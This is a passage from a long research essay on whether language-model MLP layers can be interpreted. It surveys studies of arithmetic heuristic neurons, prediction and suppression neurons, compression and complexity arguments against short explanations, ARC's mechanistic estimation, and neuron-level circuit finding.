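| 100,000 | 51% | 20 | 3.2 |

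GPT-3 has about 4.7 million MLP neurons, so 100,000 is about 2% of them.

Training favors such nudges because they can lower the loss. Suppose a neuron fires in a certain set of contexts and adds a small amount δ to the logit of "the". Let p be the average probability the model already gave "the" in those contexts, and let f be how often "the" comes next. The average loss there changes by about −δ(f − p). If p is 5% and f is 6%, a nudge of 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.0001 nats. This holds whether or not a person could name the contexts. Every neuron's output vector affects all the logits at once, so the same neuron could have one large effect that people understand and thousands of small ones that they don't.

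*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which scores the individual weights of a one-layer model, includes a case where the model predicts a token that none of its components ranks first. The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". Its logits are the sum of contributions directly from the current token, from the attention layer and from the MLP layer, which are largest for "Mrs", "ely" and "ATION" respectively. "E" has the highest total because it is the only token that scores fairly high in all three. The MLP layer's contribution alone would wrongly suggest the completion "ACETYLCHOLINATION".

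### Rules for arithmetic

Evidence for simple rules goes back at least to *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), which counted how many different tokens were needed to account for 95% of a neuron's activations. In the lower half of the largest models, one to five tokens accounted for that share in a substantial proportion of neurons. These neurons are easy to describe, at least in terms of what activates them.

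The most detailed evidence comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, in which Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters answer arithmetic prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, their main example, every whole number up to 1,000 is a single token, so the model has to produce the whole answer in one prediction. To locate the computation, they ran the model on one problem, replaced one component's output with its output on a different problem, and measured how much this shifted the probabilities of the two answers. Only a few attention heads mattered, and these copied the numbers and the operator to the last position. The MLP layers in the second half of the model then produced the answer.

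Nikankin and colleagues repeated the test on single neurons. The model could still solve the problems with only 200 neurons in each of these layers, about 1.5% of the total, if the rest stayed at their average activation. About 45% of the important neurons for each operator were unique to that operator.

Plotting a neuron's activation on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other, showed what the neuron responded to. One neuron in layer 24 was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and its output vector raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded to a remainder, for example by activating when the first number was even. Neurons that depended on only one of the two numbers often wrote information for later layers instead of raising the logits of possible answers.

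Rough rules like these can combine into an exact answer. As a simplified example, suppose the correct answer to a subtraction problem is 158. One neuron adds 1 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, a second does the same for every number from 140 to 160, and a third for every number that ends in 8. These additions total 3 for 158 and at most 2 for any other number, although none of the three neurons performs subtraction in any ordinary sense.

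An automated procedure compared each important neuron with a list of rule types the researchers had drawn up after looking at the grids. If more than 60% of the problems matched, the neuron counted as an example of the rule. The procedure classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator. When the researchers removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The model still got many answers right because several other rules supported them. Removing neurons from all the rules that applied to a given problem reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number from rules that didn't apply.

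The model's mistakes also look like those of a system that adds up the contributions of its rules. Nikankin and colleagues found that, on average, more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, although they had expected too few to apply. On the problems it got wrong, the rules together contributed slightly less to the logit of the correct answer.

For arithmetic, then, there is good evidence for the weak form and very little for the strong form. But rules are unusually easy to find in arithmetic. Researchers can arrange all the problems on a grid, which they can't do with ordinary text, and any regular pattern is easy to see there. Mathematics also already has names for ranges and remainders. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the rule types in human terms. With a threshold of 60%, a neuron can also match a rule and still do a good deal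 that the rule does not describe, and they found no clear pattern in the neurons that the procedure failed to classify.

### Are the rules really a bag?

Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" because the rules contribute to the answer in no particular order. Later studies found more organization. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that models solve these problems digit by digit, with separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds. It examined the 20 neurons most specific to each digit in each of ten layers of Llama 3 8B, and many had the patterns Nikankin and colleagues had found. The rules may therefore be parts of a procedure for each digit rather than an alternative to one, though the check was small and exploratory.

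*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identified 28 neurons that do most of the addition in layer 18 of a Llama model. Removing them lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons, which make up more than 99% of the layer, lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, and each group reads and writes waves that repeat at a certain interval along the number line. A wave that repeats every ten numbers, for instance, depends only on the last digit. So at least in this layer, addition depends mostly on a few neurons with large effects rather than on thousands of nudges that are each too small to notice.

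*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), from Anthropic, had already reported a similar division of labor in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers studied it with a transcoder that had 30 million features and covered all the model's layers. For the problem 36 + 59, they traced two parallel paths. The approximate path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrives at "the sum is near 92". The exact path uses a feature that works like an entry in an addition table: if one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, the sum ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. When the researchers asked the model how it had solved the problem, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

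The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contains no explicit sums. One example was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for which the model predicts the year 1995. A volume's year is its number plus the year before the first volume. That earlier year ends in 9, so the year of volume 36 ends in 5. To test the feature, Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the one for two numbers that end in 9, and the prediction changed to 1998, consistent with 9 + 9 = 18. Most of this effect went through later features, and the direct effect on the output was weak. Someone who saw only the citations might have taken the feature for an unexplained statistical habit, but all of these cases involve adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9.

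Arora and colleagues found the same types of features in single neurons, which, unlike the transcoder's features, are the model's own units. They tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 addition problems. One neuron in layer 21 tracked the last digit of the sum, and one in layer 28 tracked the tens digit. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that in earlier ablation studies, removing arithmetic neurons severely damaged arithmetic but left many other abilities comparatively intact.

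The evidence outside arithmetic is more mixed. Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model short medical cases and asked which symptom a doctor should ask about next. For a woman with signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, the features formed a sensible chain from her symptoms to the diagnosis and then to its other symptoms. For a man with fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure received input from the swollen ankles, which makes medical sense. Features for a blocked coronary artery also contributed, but they received only weak input from each symptom. Lindsey and colleagues write that the model seems to use many heuristics in parallel, some more medically sound than others. The machine-bias account predicts weak inputs from many sources, but the method misses part of the computation, so it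 may have missed a stronger input.

### Prediction and suppression neurons

Researchers can study neurons' direct effects on the logits without choosing a task. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark sorted neurons by these effects in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024). Some neurons have effects close to zero on almost all tokens and very large effects on a few. They call such a neuron a prediction neuron if its large effects are mostly positive and a suppression neuron if they are mostly negative. For example, a prediction neuron might raise the logits of tokens that end in "-ing" and hardly affect the rest.

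In the models Lad and colleagues examined, prediction neurons first appeared about halfway through the layers and were most common about 85% of the way through. Suppression neurons outnumbered them in the final layers. Once prediction neurons appeared, the models' intermediate predictions, estimated by applying the unembedding after each layer, approached the final prediction much faster. Lad and colleagues suggest that the neurons work as an ensemble, with each one casting a "vote" for the next token.

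They tested this idea on the ending "-ing". Using 32 highly active prediction and suppression neurons from GPT-2 XL, they trained simple classifiers to tell whether the next token would be "ing". Classifiers that used several neurons were more accurate than any that used only one, and those that used groups of prediction neurons were even more accurate than the model itself was on average. The comparison with the model favors the classifiers, because they only had to answer yes or no, while the model had to choose from its whole vocabulary. But the higher accuracy with several neurons suggests that the evidence for "-ing" is distributed over them.

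Lad and colleagues also removed whole layers or swapped neighboring ones. Without further training, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, though changes to the first layer were catastrophic. We would expect this robustness if many components each contributed a small amount to the same prediction. However, later layers can also compensate for a missing one, so the missing layer may still have had an important and specific function.

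These results fit the weak form well. A neuron that promotes "-ing" has a describable effect, even if no single neuron determines the prediction. The results are less informative about the strong form, because the definition selects neurons with a concentrated effect on a few tokens, which are the easiest to describe. Even in Microsoft's Phi models, where such neurons were several times as common as in GPT-2 or Pythia, prediction neurons made up at most about 15% of a layer and suppression neurons about 25%. Some of the remaining neurons may spread tiny nudges over the whole vocabulary, which would fit the strong form. Others probably write information for later layers, and their direct effects on the logits would then look like noise even if the neurons had a clear function.

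### The French neuron

A readable neuron can also be less well understood than it seems. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, suggested in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* that the French neuron of Gurnee and colleagues might do something inexplicable within French text. Ryan Greenblatt, another participant, supported this by arguing that a model may have many neurons that look roughly like French neurons, and it would gain little if they all did the same thing. Each one probably does something more specific. Much of the neuron's value to the model might be in the difference between its real activation and the activation we would predict from the label "French".

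A made-up example shows how a good label could miss so much. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a text collection are French. A neuron's activation is 0 at every other token. It is 1 at half of the French tokens and 3 at the other half, for unknown reasons. The best prediction from the label "French" is 2 at every French token and 0 elsewhere. These predictions account for 80% of the variance in the neuron's activation and have a correlation of 0.89 with it, so the label would seem to be an excellent explanation even though it explains none of the variation within French.

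The variation in activation that the label misses could easily be more useful than the part it captures. A constant activation of 2 would add the same vector to the residual stream at every French token, which helps the model favor French words over English ones. But after a few sentences of French, other neurons probably already indicate the language, so this vector would help little. The difference between an activation of 1 and an activation of 3 could help the model choose between French words.

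Nanda, who had supervised the work on the neuron, agreed that the neuron probably had a more nuanced role than detecting French. He had brought it up only to show that models have more structure than random networks. Greenblatt replied that he worried we need much higher standards than that. In a later comment, he imagined the same problem for the concept of truth. Researchers might find 30,000 features that all look somewhat like truth, declining smoothly from the best match to the worst, with no exact match. The labels would be too vague to distinguish one feature from another, but each would be roughly right, so this is not quite the strong form.

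The argument shows only that the label does not describe the difference, which may still be meaningful. Quirke and Heindrich (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, described part of what was missing for a similar neuron, which activates on German text. They found neurons in later layers that recognize common German sequences of tokens and promote the next token, but only when the German neuron is active. So one of the German neuron's functions is to switch on other rules. Early in training, the circuit that detects German was useful partly because it helped to predict which tokens are common in German, while the rules for particular sequences formed separately. The two gradually came together later. This is an example of the weak form, because the computation consists of several simple rules that make sense once we know how they fit together. Smaller variations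 in the German neuron's activation may still have further effects that nobody has described.

### The heuristics hypothesis

Nanda said in the dialogue that he expects models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in complicated ways. A 2024 essay, *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, develops this into a general hypothesis about neural networks and presents it as speculation. It defines a heuristic as a local, simple and interpretable function that the network has learned from training data. For example, one heuristic might add 5 along the direction for "dog" when the features for dog ears and a dog snout are both present. Under this hypothesis, each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. Search and planning, if a model does them, would also be made of heuristics.

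One proposal is to study heuristics instead of features. Features would matter only as the inputs and outputs of heuristics, so researchers would not need to find the one true list of features. Several different sets of heuristics could acceptably explain the same computation. A modest goal would be to break down what a model does at a single prediction into perhaps a thousand to a million heuristics, which other language models could then help sort.

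This hypothesis contradicts the strong form, since it makes interpretability part of the definition of a heuristic. It also has a serious weakness, which the author admits, that we can decompose almost anything into heuristics if we allow enough of them. For instance, adding two numbers below 1,000 breaks down into a million rules such as "if the numbers are 226 and 68, answer 294". Anyone can read each rule, but the list would fit a calculator as well as a language model. Finding a set of rules that reproduces a network's behavior is therefore not evidence of anything unless there are far fewer rules than cases.

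The author replies that it is easier to falsify the claim that people will be able to understand the rules. One reader objected that this claim doesn't follow from the hypothesis, since logic gates are simple but we cannot understand a computer by reading a list of its gates. The author thought that people would rarely need to understand so many heuristics at once, and that automated methods would help. The author also warns that simple rules are easier to find than complicated computations, so the published examples probably make networks look more rule-like than they are. The arithmetic studies are open to this criticism, because researchers chose a task in which they could recognize rules.

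Such claims can be tested by writing down the candidate rules before looking inside the model. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) did this for the task of comparing two quantities with units, such as 3 kilometers and 500 meters. The structure of the task suggested the correct rule and several possible heuristics. The study tested how well each candidate predicted the model's answers, and whether interventions on the model's activations changed the answers as the candidate implied. These tests could have favored the correct rule, but the study concludes that the models use heuristics specific to numbers and to units. However, this method can only compare rules that someone has thought of, so it would never discover a rule that matches no human concept.

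### What would refute the strong form

The arithmetic results refute the strong form of this view only for arithmetic. A general test would need ordinary text and a sample of neurons or transcoder features that researchers had not selected for readability. Researchers would have to sample these units in proportion to their effect on the loss and include the many with small effects. They would then run the substitution test on new text, replacing the activations of all the units at once with predictions from short descriptions, because small nudges look unimportant when tested one at a time.

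If the model's loss hardly rose, the strong form would be false, because the descriptions would have captured most of what the units contribute, including the variation within categories such as French. People disagree about how small the rise must be, and some participants in the 2023 dialogue argued for a standard of 99% of performance.

A failure would be harder to interpret. If descriptions of neurons recovered little of the loss, the neurons might be made of meaningless nudges, they might be mixtures of meaningful features in superposition, or the describer might have missed a pattern. It would favor the strong form if the part that the descriptions missed stayed about the same size as researchers tried better units and better describers. That part should also consist of many small contributions that push in the same direction, since contributions with random signs would mostly cancel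 and the model could do without them. If the missed part instead shrank as researchers moved from neurons to features, this would favor the superposition account.

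## The view that no short explanation exists

Some critics of interpretability argue that an MLP layer has no description much shorter than its weights. If they are right, better units and better describers cannot shrink the unexplained part of the layer.

### Terabytes and a paragraph

The most common argument is about size. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) makes it roughly as follows:

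1. An advanced model's abilities are in its weights, which fill terabytes.
2. A person can work with an explanation of about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
3. If a paragraph captured what the model does, a far smaller model could do the same, and nobody would have needed the large one.
4. So any explanation that a person can hold in mind leaves out most of what the model does.

According to this argument, a short explanation leaves out the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where many of the risks are.

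This is convincing if an explanation has to be a paragraph. But weights can be redundant, so the size of the file is only an upper limit on how long an accurate description must be. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) instead measures the complexity of a function f by its Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes it. Its "complexity gap theorem" states that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. This is because an explanation g that matched f on every input would be the same function, so K(g) would equal K(f).

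The theorem allows the explanation's errors to be extremely rare. Suppose a function checks whether a number of up to 1,000 digits is even, but gives the wrong answer for one randomly chosen number. A program that computes the function exactly has to specify that number, which takes about 3,300 bits. The explanation "it checks whether the number is even" is far shorter, and it is wrong for one input in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

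Rao also considers Lipschitz functions, whose output cannot change faster than some fixed rate, and finds that the complexity of explaining them grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Describing an arbitrary function of this kind would require listing its values on a grid. With ten points per dimension, the grid has 100 points in two dimensions and 10¹²²⁸⁸ in a residual stream as wide as GPT-3's. This exponential growth applies to the hardest functions in the class. Others are much simpler, such as the average of the inputs, which can be described in one line in any number of dimensions. We can't determine from the bound whether a trained MLP layer is more like the average or the hardest functions.

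A long explanation can also be easy to use. Nobody can summarize an encyclopedia in a paragraph without losing most of it, but readers can look up an article and understand it. An MLP layer that stored millions of unrelated facts would be as hard to summarize, even if every part were readable. The compression argument applies equally to such a layer and to one full of machine bias. Rao's results are consistent with this, since they show that an explanation for a limited range of inputs can be much simpler than one for all inputs.

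Local explanations are less helpful for edge cases, because someone who wants to know whether a model will ever do something dangerous has to know which explanation to look up.

AI Frontiers recommends looking for patterns of activity across many neurons rather than concluding that models are incomprehensible. It compares models to the weather, which meteorologists study without tracing every molecule. Temperature and pressure are very short descriptions of an enormous number of molecules, so if the comparison holds, some of a model's behavior also has a short description, though not in terms of its smallest parts.

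### Rules and expert systems

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues by contradiction that no set of human-readable rules can completely describe what a large language model does. Such a set would amount to an expert system, a type of program from the 1980s whose developers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems turned out to be much weaker than language models. Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly the ones that rules cannot capture.

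The history shows only that the rules people managed to write down were too weak. It is not evidence about the rules, possibly millions of them, that researchers might extract from a trained network. A ReLU layer is already a list of if-then rules, one for each neuron, and a program that followed them would do exactly what the layer does. If someone objects that these rules are not human-readable, the argument then assumes that no readable rules could be equally capable, which is what it was supposed to prove.

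Cheng offers a separate reason for this assumption, using an ancient Chinese story about a cook who carves an ox with perfect skill. The best angle for the cook's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade already is, which depends on the force of the last cut. Cheng argues that no number of discrete rules can capture variables that all depend on one another continuously. Yet the planets also continuously affect one another's motion, and Newton's laws, which fit on a single page, describe this. Cheng counts mathematical formulas among the discrete tools that can only approximate reality, but an approximation may be good enough for the purpose.

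Cheng also doubts that a larger model could explain a smaller one, because someone would then have to explain the larger model, and so on forever. The substitution test avoids this problem because it checks the description itself, so we don't have to trust the model that wrote it. Cheng still sees value in interpretability research that builds local understanding and narrows the most dangerous blind spots.

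### Processes without shortcuts

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to run it. His examples are cellular automata. A simple one is a row of black and white cells, with a rule that sets each cell's next color based on its current color and those of its two neighbors. Wolfram proposed that for some rules, the only way to find the colors after a million steps is to work through every step. If language models also run processes without shortcuts, and a simple explanation would be a shortcut, then some of their behavior has no simple explanation.

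Forbidden Facts, a 2023 project, arrived at this idea by studying how Llama 2 chat models follow an instruction not to say a certain word. For example, a model was told to answer truthfully with a single word, but never to say "California", and was then asked which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in. Forbidding the correct answer instead of an incorrect one lowered the odds of the correct answer by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

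To find out how, the researchers split the final residual stream of the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 contributions: one from the original token vector, 1,024 from attention heads and 32 from MLP layers. They replaced these one by one and measured the effect on the odds. It took 35 components to account for the suppression. If they contributed equally, each would lower the odds by a factor of only about 1.2. Seven of the 35 were MLP layers, which the researchers set aside because there was little earlier work on reverse-engineering them.

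The other 28 were attention heads, which worked in various ways. Even the most important ones seemed to rely on faulty heuristics. Some lowered the score of whatever word they attended to, which was sometimes not the forbidden one. The researchers used this to make the model answer incorrectly. When the forbidden word was "floor", the model correctly answered "California". When they described the model as an obedient assistant "from California", it answered "Bay". They then gave up on a full description of the mechanism, since it would have to account for many such quirks.

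The researchers presented irreducibility as a conjecture, and their project is weak evidence for it. They understood one of the quirks well enough to predict a mistake that nobody had seen before. They also found no similar trick for the 70-billion-parameter version, though they did not try very hard and it had almost as many suppressing components (34). Above all, the project provides little evidence about MLP layers, because the researchers did not examine them.

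The argument also has a gap, because a process without a shortcut can still have a short, readable mechanism. The rule of a cellular automaton fits on one line, even when there is no quick way to predict the outcome. A single MLP layer has only one nonlinear step, so it has no long process to skip. Irreducibility is more plausible for a long generated text, in which each token depends on all the earlier ones.

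### What a formal result proves

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies how far an SAE or a transcoder can depart from the model it stands in for when someone rewords the input. Its title may suggest a proof that explanation is impossible, but the paper's question is narrower.

Let H be a set of vectors that the layer might receive after such changes. A transcoder TC is δ-equivalent to the MLP layer on H if, for every vector h in H,

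‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ

The left side is the largest difference in any entry of the output. For an SAE on the residual stream, the condition is ‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ. Ladner and Althoff call a replacement network faithful if δ is "sufficiently small", but they don't give a threshold.

Their main proposition is about an algorithm that tries to certify a value of δ when H is a box, meaning that each entry of h can vary independently within an interval. If the algorithm certifies δ, the bound holds for every vector in the box. With a stream of width d and a dictionary of m items, its running time grows in proportion to d²m and its memory use in proportion to dm. The algorithm can fail to certify a true bound, so Ladner and Althoff also search for inputs that produce large differences. The true worst case lies between the largest difference they find and the smallest bound they can certify.

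In GPT-2, both of these limits were higher in later layers, so the replacement networks really were less faithful there. The differences were generally larger for transcoders than for SAEs, which have an easier task. Training the layer-6 SAE further with a penalty on the worst case reduced the certified bound by about 90%.

Ladner and Althoff also measured how many of the 20 most active features stayed the same under attack. When the attacks replaced one word with a synonym, about 8 or 9 of the 20 remained in the least stable layer of the GPT-2 SAEs, compared with 16 or 17 for the transcoders. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, about 2 remained for the SAEs and 11 for the transcoders. Some of these features may have changed for good reason, because GPT-2's own prediction changed for 21% of the single-word replacements.

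The proposition does not depend on how the weights were obtained, so it applies to trained MLP layers, which the experiments used. The assumption about boxes is more restrictive, because a box contains many vectors that no text would produce. A replacement network could fail somewhere in the box and still be accurate for every real sentence. The guarantees also cover only one layer at a time. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes were about five times too small to link the guarantees of neighboring layers.

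Even if all these assumptions held exactly, the result would not show that short explanations are impossible. A large δ means that one transcoder is a poor substitute for the layer. Another might be better, as the improved SAE illustrates. Length is also not part of the definition, and the GPT-2 transcoders have 24,576 items per layer, eight times the number of neurons they replace.

### Explainability as an assumption

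Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, disputes the claim that interpretability is impossible in any meaningful sense. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he argues that neural networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves", so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. He also gives examples of useful partial explanations. For example, the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns, helped researchers design better models of another type.

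These examples show that some understanding is possible. The comparison with biology is a better reason to try than to expect success. People design the architecture and training method, but training sets the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown". Full access to the weights makes experiments much easier but doesn't guarantee that there is anything simple to find.

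Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a conjecture they call the principle of explanatory optimism. Its strong form says that humans can understand everything important for the behavior of a suitable class of intelligent systems. Its weak form says that they can understand most of the important behavior. The principle assumes that people can use good explanations, memory aids and as much time as they need. It would be false if models relied heavily on "alien concepts", which affect what a model does but which no one can translate into human terms. A concept that people haven't learned yet doesn't count as alien.

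An alien concept would be as unreadable as machine bias, but it could still be a single, coherent idea that a model uses constantly, whereas machine bias would not represent any idea.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument for the principle, and ask others to prove or refute it. They do argue that a network that performs well on new data must have learned regularities, and that regularities make compression possible. This is a good reason to expect a model to have a much shorter description than a table of all its outputs. But the weights are already such a description, and the regularities may not allow one much shorter than the weights. They also note that compression isn't enough for understanding, since a zip file is no easier to understand than the original.

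The principle is hard to test because it doesn't define the class of systems or how to measure "most". *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) also describes mechanistic interpretability as guided by the belief that networks have a human-understandable description, and proposes that theorists help formalize the field's assumptions. For a single MLP layer, the weak form could mean that readable descriptions recover most of the loss, which researchers can measure.

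### Explanations that nobody has to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, drops the requirement that people understand the explanation. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation can be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible. It is meant to help an algorithm estimate the network's average behavior. The benchmark is random sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results.

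Knowing a circuit's structure can make it easier to estimate its output correctly. For example, suppose a circuit computes (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), where each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each inner AND is true a quarter of the time. Someone who treats them as independent would estimate that the whole circuit is true 1/16 of the time. The correct answer is 1/8, because only three inputs have to be 1. The useful explanation is that x₂ appears twice, and an algorithm that uses this fact can get the right answer without running the circuit.

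ARC's general conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Let M be an architecture with parameters θ, and let its input have two random parts, c and x. The goal is to estimate the average output over x for a given c. The principle states that every architecture has an estimator G such that, for any θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, for which the following holds at every tolerance ε:

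- G takes at most a constant factor longer than running the network 1/ε² times.
- E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]
- G is mechanistic.

The right side of the inequality is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples, so G must be at least as accurate as sampling with about the same amount of computation. The random context c prevents π from simply containing the answer.

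ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimate must be derived from the network's structure, without assuming that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, and its explanation gives no reason to expect any output but 0. If someone checks 100 inputs and the network outputs 1 on all of them, sampling gives an estimated average output of 1. A mechanistic estimate would count only those 100 inputs as 1s, giving 100/2ⁿ, unless a better explanation showed why the output is always 1.

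The principle is only useful if someone can find the explanation. A second version is therefore that an algorithm can produce π by observing training, in about the same time training takes.

The clearest success so far is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies stacks of MLP layers of width n whose inputs are independent Gaussian random numbers. A single neuron in the first layer shows the basic idea. Its dot product with the input has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and, for typical weights in this setup, a variance of about 2. The average of its ReLU is therefore about 1/√π, or 0.56. Estimating this average by sampling, with a typical error of 0.01, would take about 6,800 random samples.

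In later layers, the values are correlated and no longer exactly Gaussian. The algorithm tracks their means and covariances and, for more accuracy, higher-order statistics called cumulants, which measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. Sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of order ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their basic method matches this on average over random weights, as n grows. If ε² is at most of order 1/n², an improved version takes time of order n/ε², a factor of n faster than sampling. The proofs assume a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions.

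The experiments used ReLU. Measured by the number of arithmetic operations, the improved method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling in networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the algorithms are often slower in running time, because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimize them for hardware.

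The MLP layers of a language model meet few of these assumptions. Their weights are trained, their inputs come from text, and attention layers sit between them. Training can make particular higher-order statistics important, and the algorithm would then need extra input specifying which ones to track. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress, but not a complete solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer and only the second set of weights trained. In 2026, Wu and colleagues still listed trained MLPs as a key open challenge. An ARC researcher wrote that the organization did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem about identifying structure, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

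The results for random networks are still relevant because they show that one can predict neurons' combined average output from their weights even when the neurons have no learned meaning. Something similar might be possible for an MLP layer that consisted mostly of machine bias, since sums of many small, independent effects are easy to estimate statistically. However, training might make the effects depend on one another in complicated ways. An estimate of average behavior also wouldn't explain why a model chose a particular word in a particular sentence.

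### Three senses of "cannot be interpreted"

Those who say that MLP layers cannot be interpreted may mean that people can't do it unaided. This is true of any large model, if only for lack of time. Studying each of GPT-3's 4.7 million MLP neurons for one minute would take about 39 years of full-time work. But that doesn't make the neurons meaningless, and researchers already use language models to write and test descriptions of them.

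A second meaning is that interpretation takes too much work with current methods. Barez and colleagues report that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, and that behavior spread over a long response is much harder to analyze. Even when researchers find a mechanism, they often can't tell whether it is the only one. AI Frontiers describes a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers took months to find a group of components involved in one task, and those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The Forbidden Facts project also took a lot of work. Better tools could change this, and how much work is acceptable depends on what someone wants to know.

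In the strongest sense, "hard to interpret" means that neither people nor machines could interpret the layers, because no description much shorter than the weights captures most of what a layer does. No one has shown this for a trained MLP layer. It would be very hard to show, because no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest description, called Kolmogorov complexity, in general.

Cryptography suggests that a network could, for all practical purposes, have no short explanation. According to ARC, most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one with feasible computing power could learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. A network's weights could then contain a simple algorithm that nobody could recover from them. But such scrambling is deliberate, and there is no evidence that ordinary training does the same. ARC hopes to avoid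 the problem by recording structure as it forms during training. One short description of a particular layer that passed the substitution test would refute the strongest claim about that layer, whereas years of failed attempts would only make the claim more plausible.

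## The view that most neurons were readable all along

By 2023, most researchers had stopped trying to interpret single neurons in language models. In 2026, several groups returned to this approach and reported much better results. They argued that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage, and that some of the best-known evidence for neurons that mix unrelated functions had an ordinary explanation. If they are right, researchers can study an MLP layer without first training a second network to decompose it, and most neurons have a function that can be described in one sentence.

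### How many neurons a behavior needs

Researchers who want to explain a model's behavior look for a circuit, a small set of units that produces the behavior. One reason for preferring SAEs was that circuits of SAE features had been much smaller than circuits of neurons. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues at the research organization Transluce showed that this difference came mostly from how others had made the comparison.

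Their main test was grammatical agreement. Llama 3.1 8B reads an unfinished sentence, such as "The parents", and the score m is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". To test a circuit, they run the model while holding every unit outside it at its average activation. Two ratios describe how good the circuit is:

Faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Completeness = (m(everything else) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

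Here "nothing" means all units are set to their averages. Suppose the score is 4 for the full model and 0 with nothing. A score of 3.8 with the circuit alone gives a faithfulness of 0.95, and a score of 0.2 with everything except the circuit gives a completeness of 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model can't do the task without it.

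Earlier studies treated the entries of the MLP layer's output vector as neurons. These entries are coordinates of the residual stream, computed after the second matrix has mixed the real neurons together, and nothing in the architecture gives any one coordinate a special role. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the second matrix, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

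Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by choosing the neurons better. Ablating each of the model's 459,000 MLP neurons separately would be slow, so researchers use gradients, which measure how much the score would change if an activation changed slightly. Multiplying a neuron's gradient by the difference between its activations on "The parents" and "The parent" gives an estimate of its contribution. The estimate can be poor because the gradient changes between the two prompts. A common remedy is to average the gradient over several points between them. Arora and colleagues instead used a method called RelP, which makes the rest of the model easier to analyze by holding three parts fixed at their values on the actual prompt: the attention patterns, the divisor that rescales the stream, and the factor 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) in the SiLU function.

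Suppose RelP is assigning credit in a gated neuron whose gate value is 2 and input value is 3. SiLU(2) is 2 × 0.88, so the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3, or about 5.3. If the 0.88 is held fixed, multiplying each value by its gradient gives the gate and the input 5.3 each, which adds up to twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two such quantities, so that the credits sum to the activation.

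With this method, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neurons did as well as features from an existing set of SAEs. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

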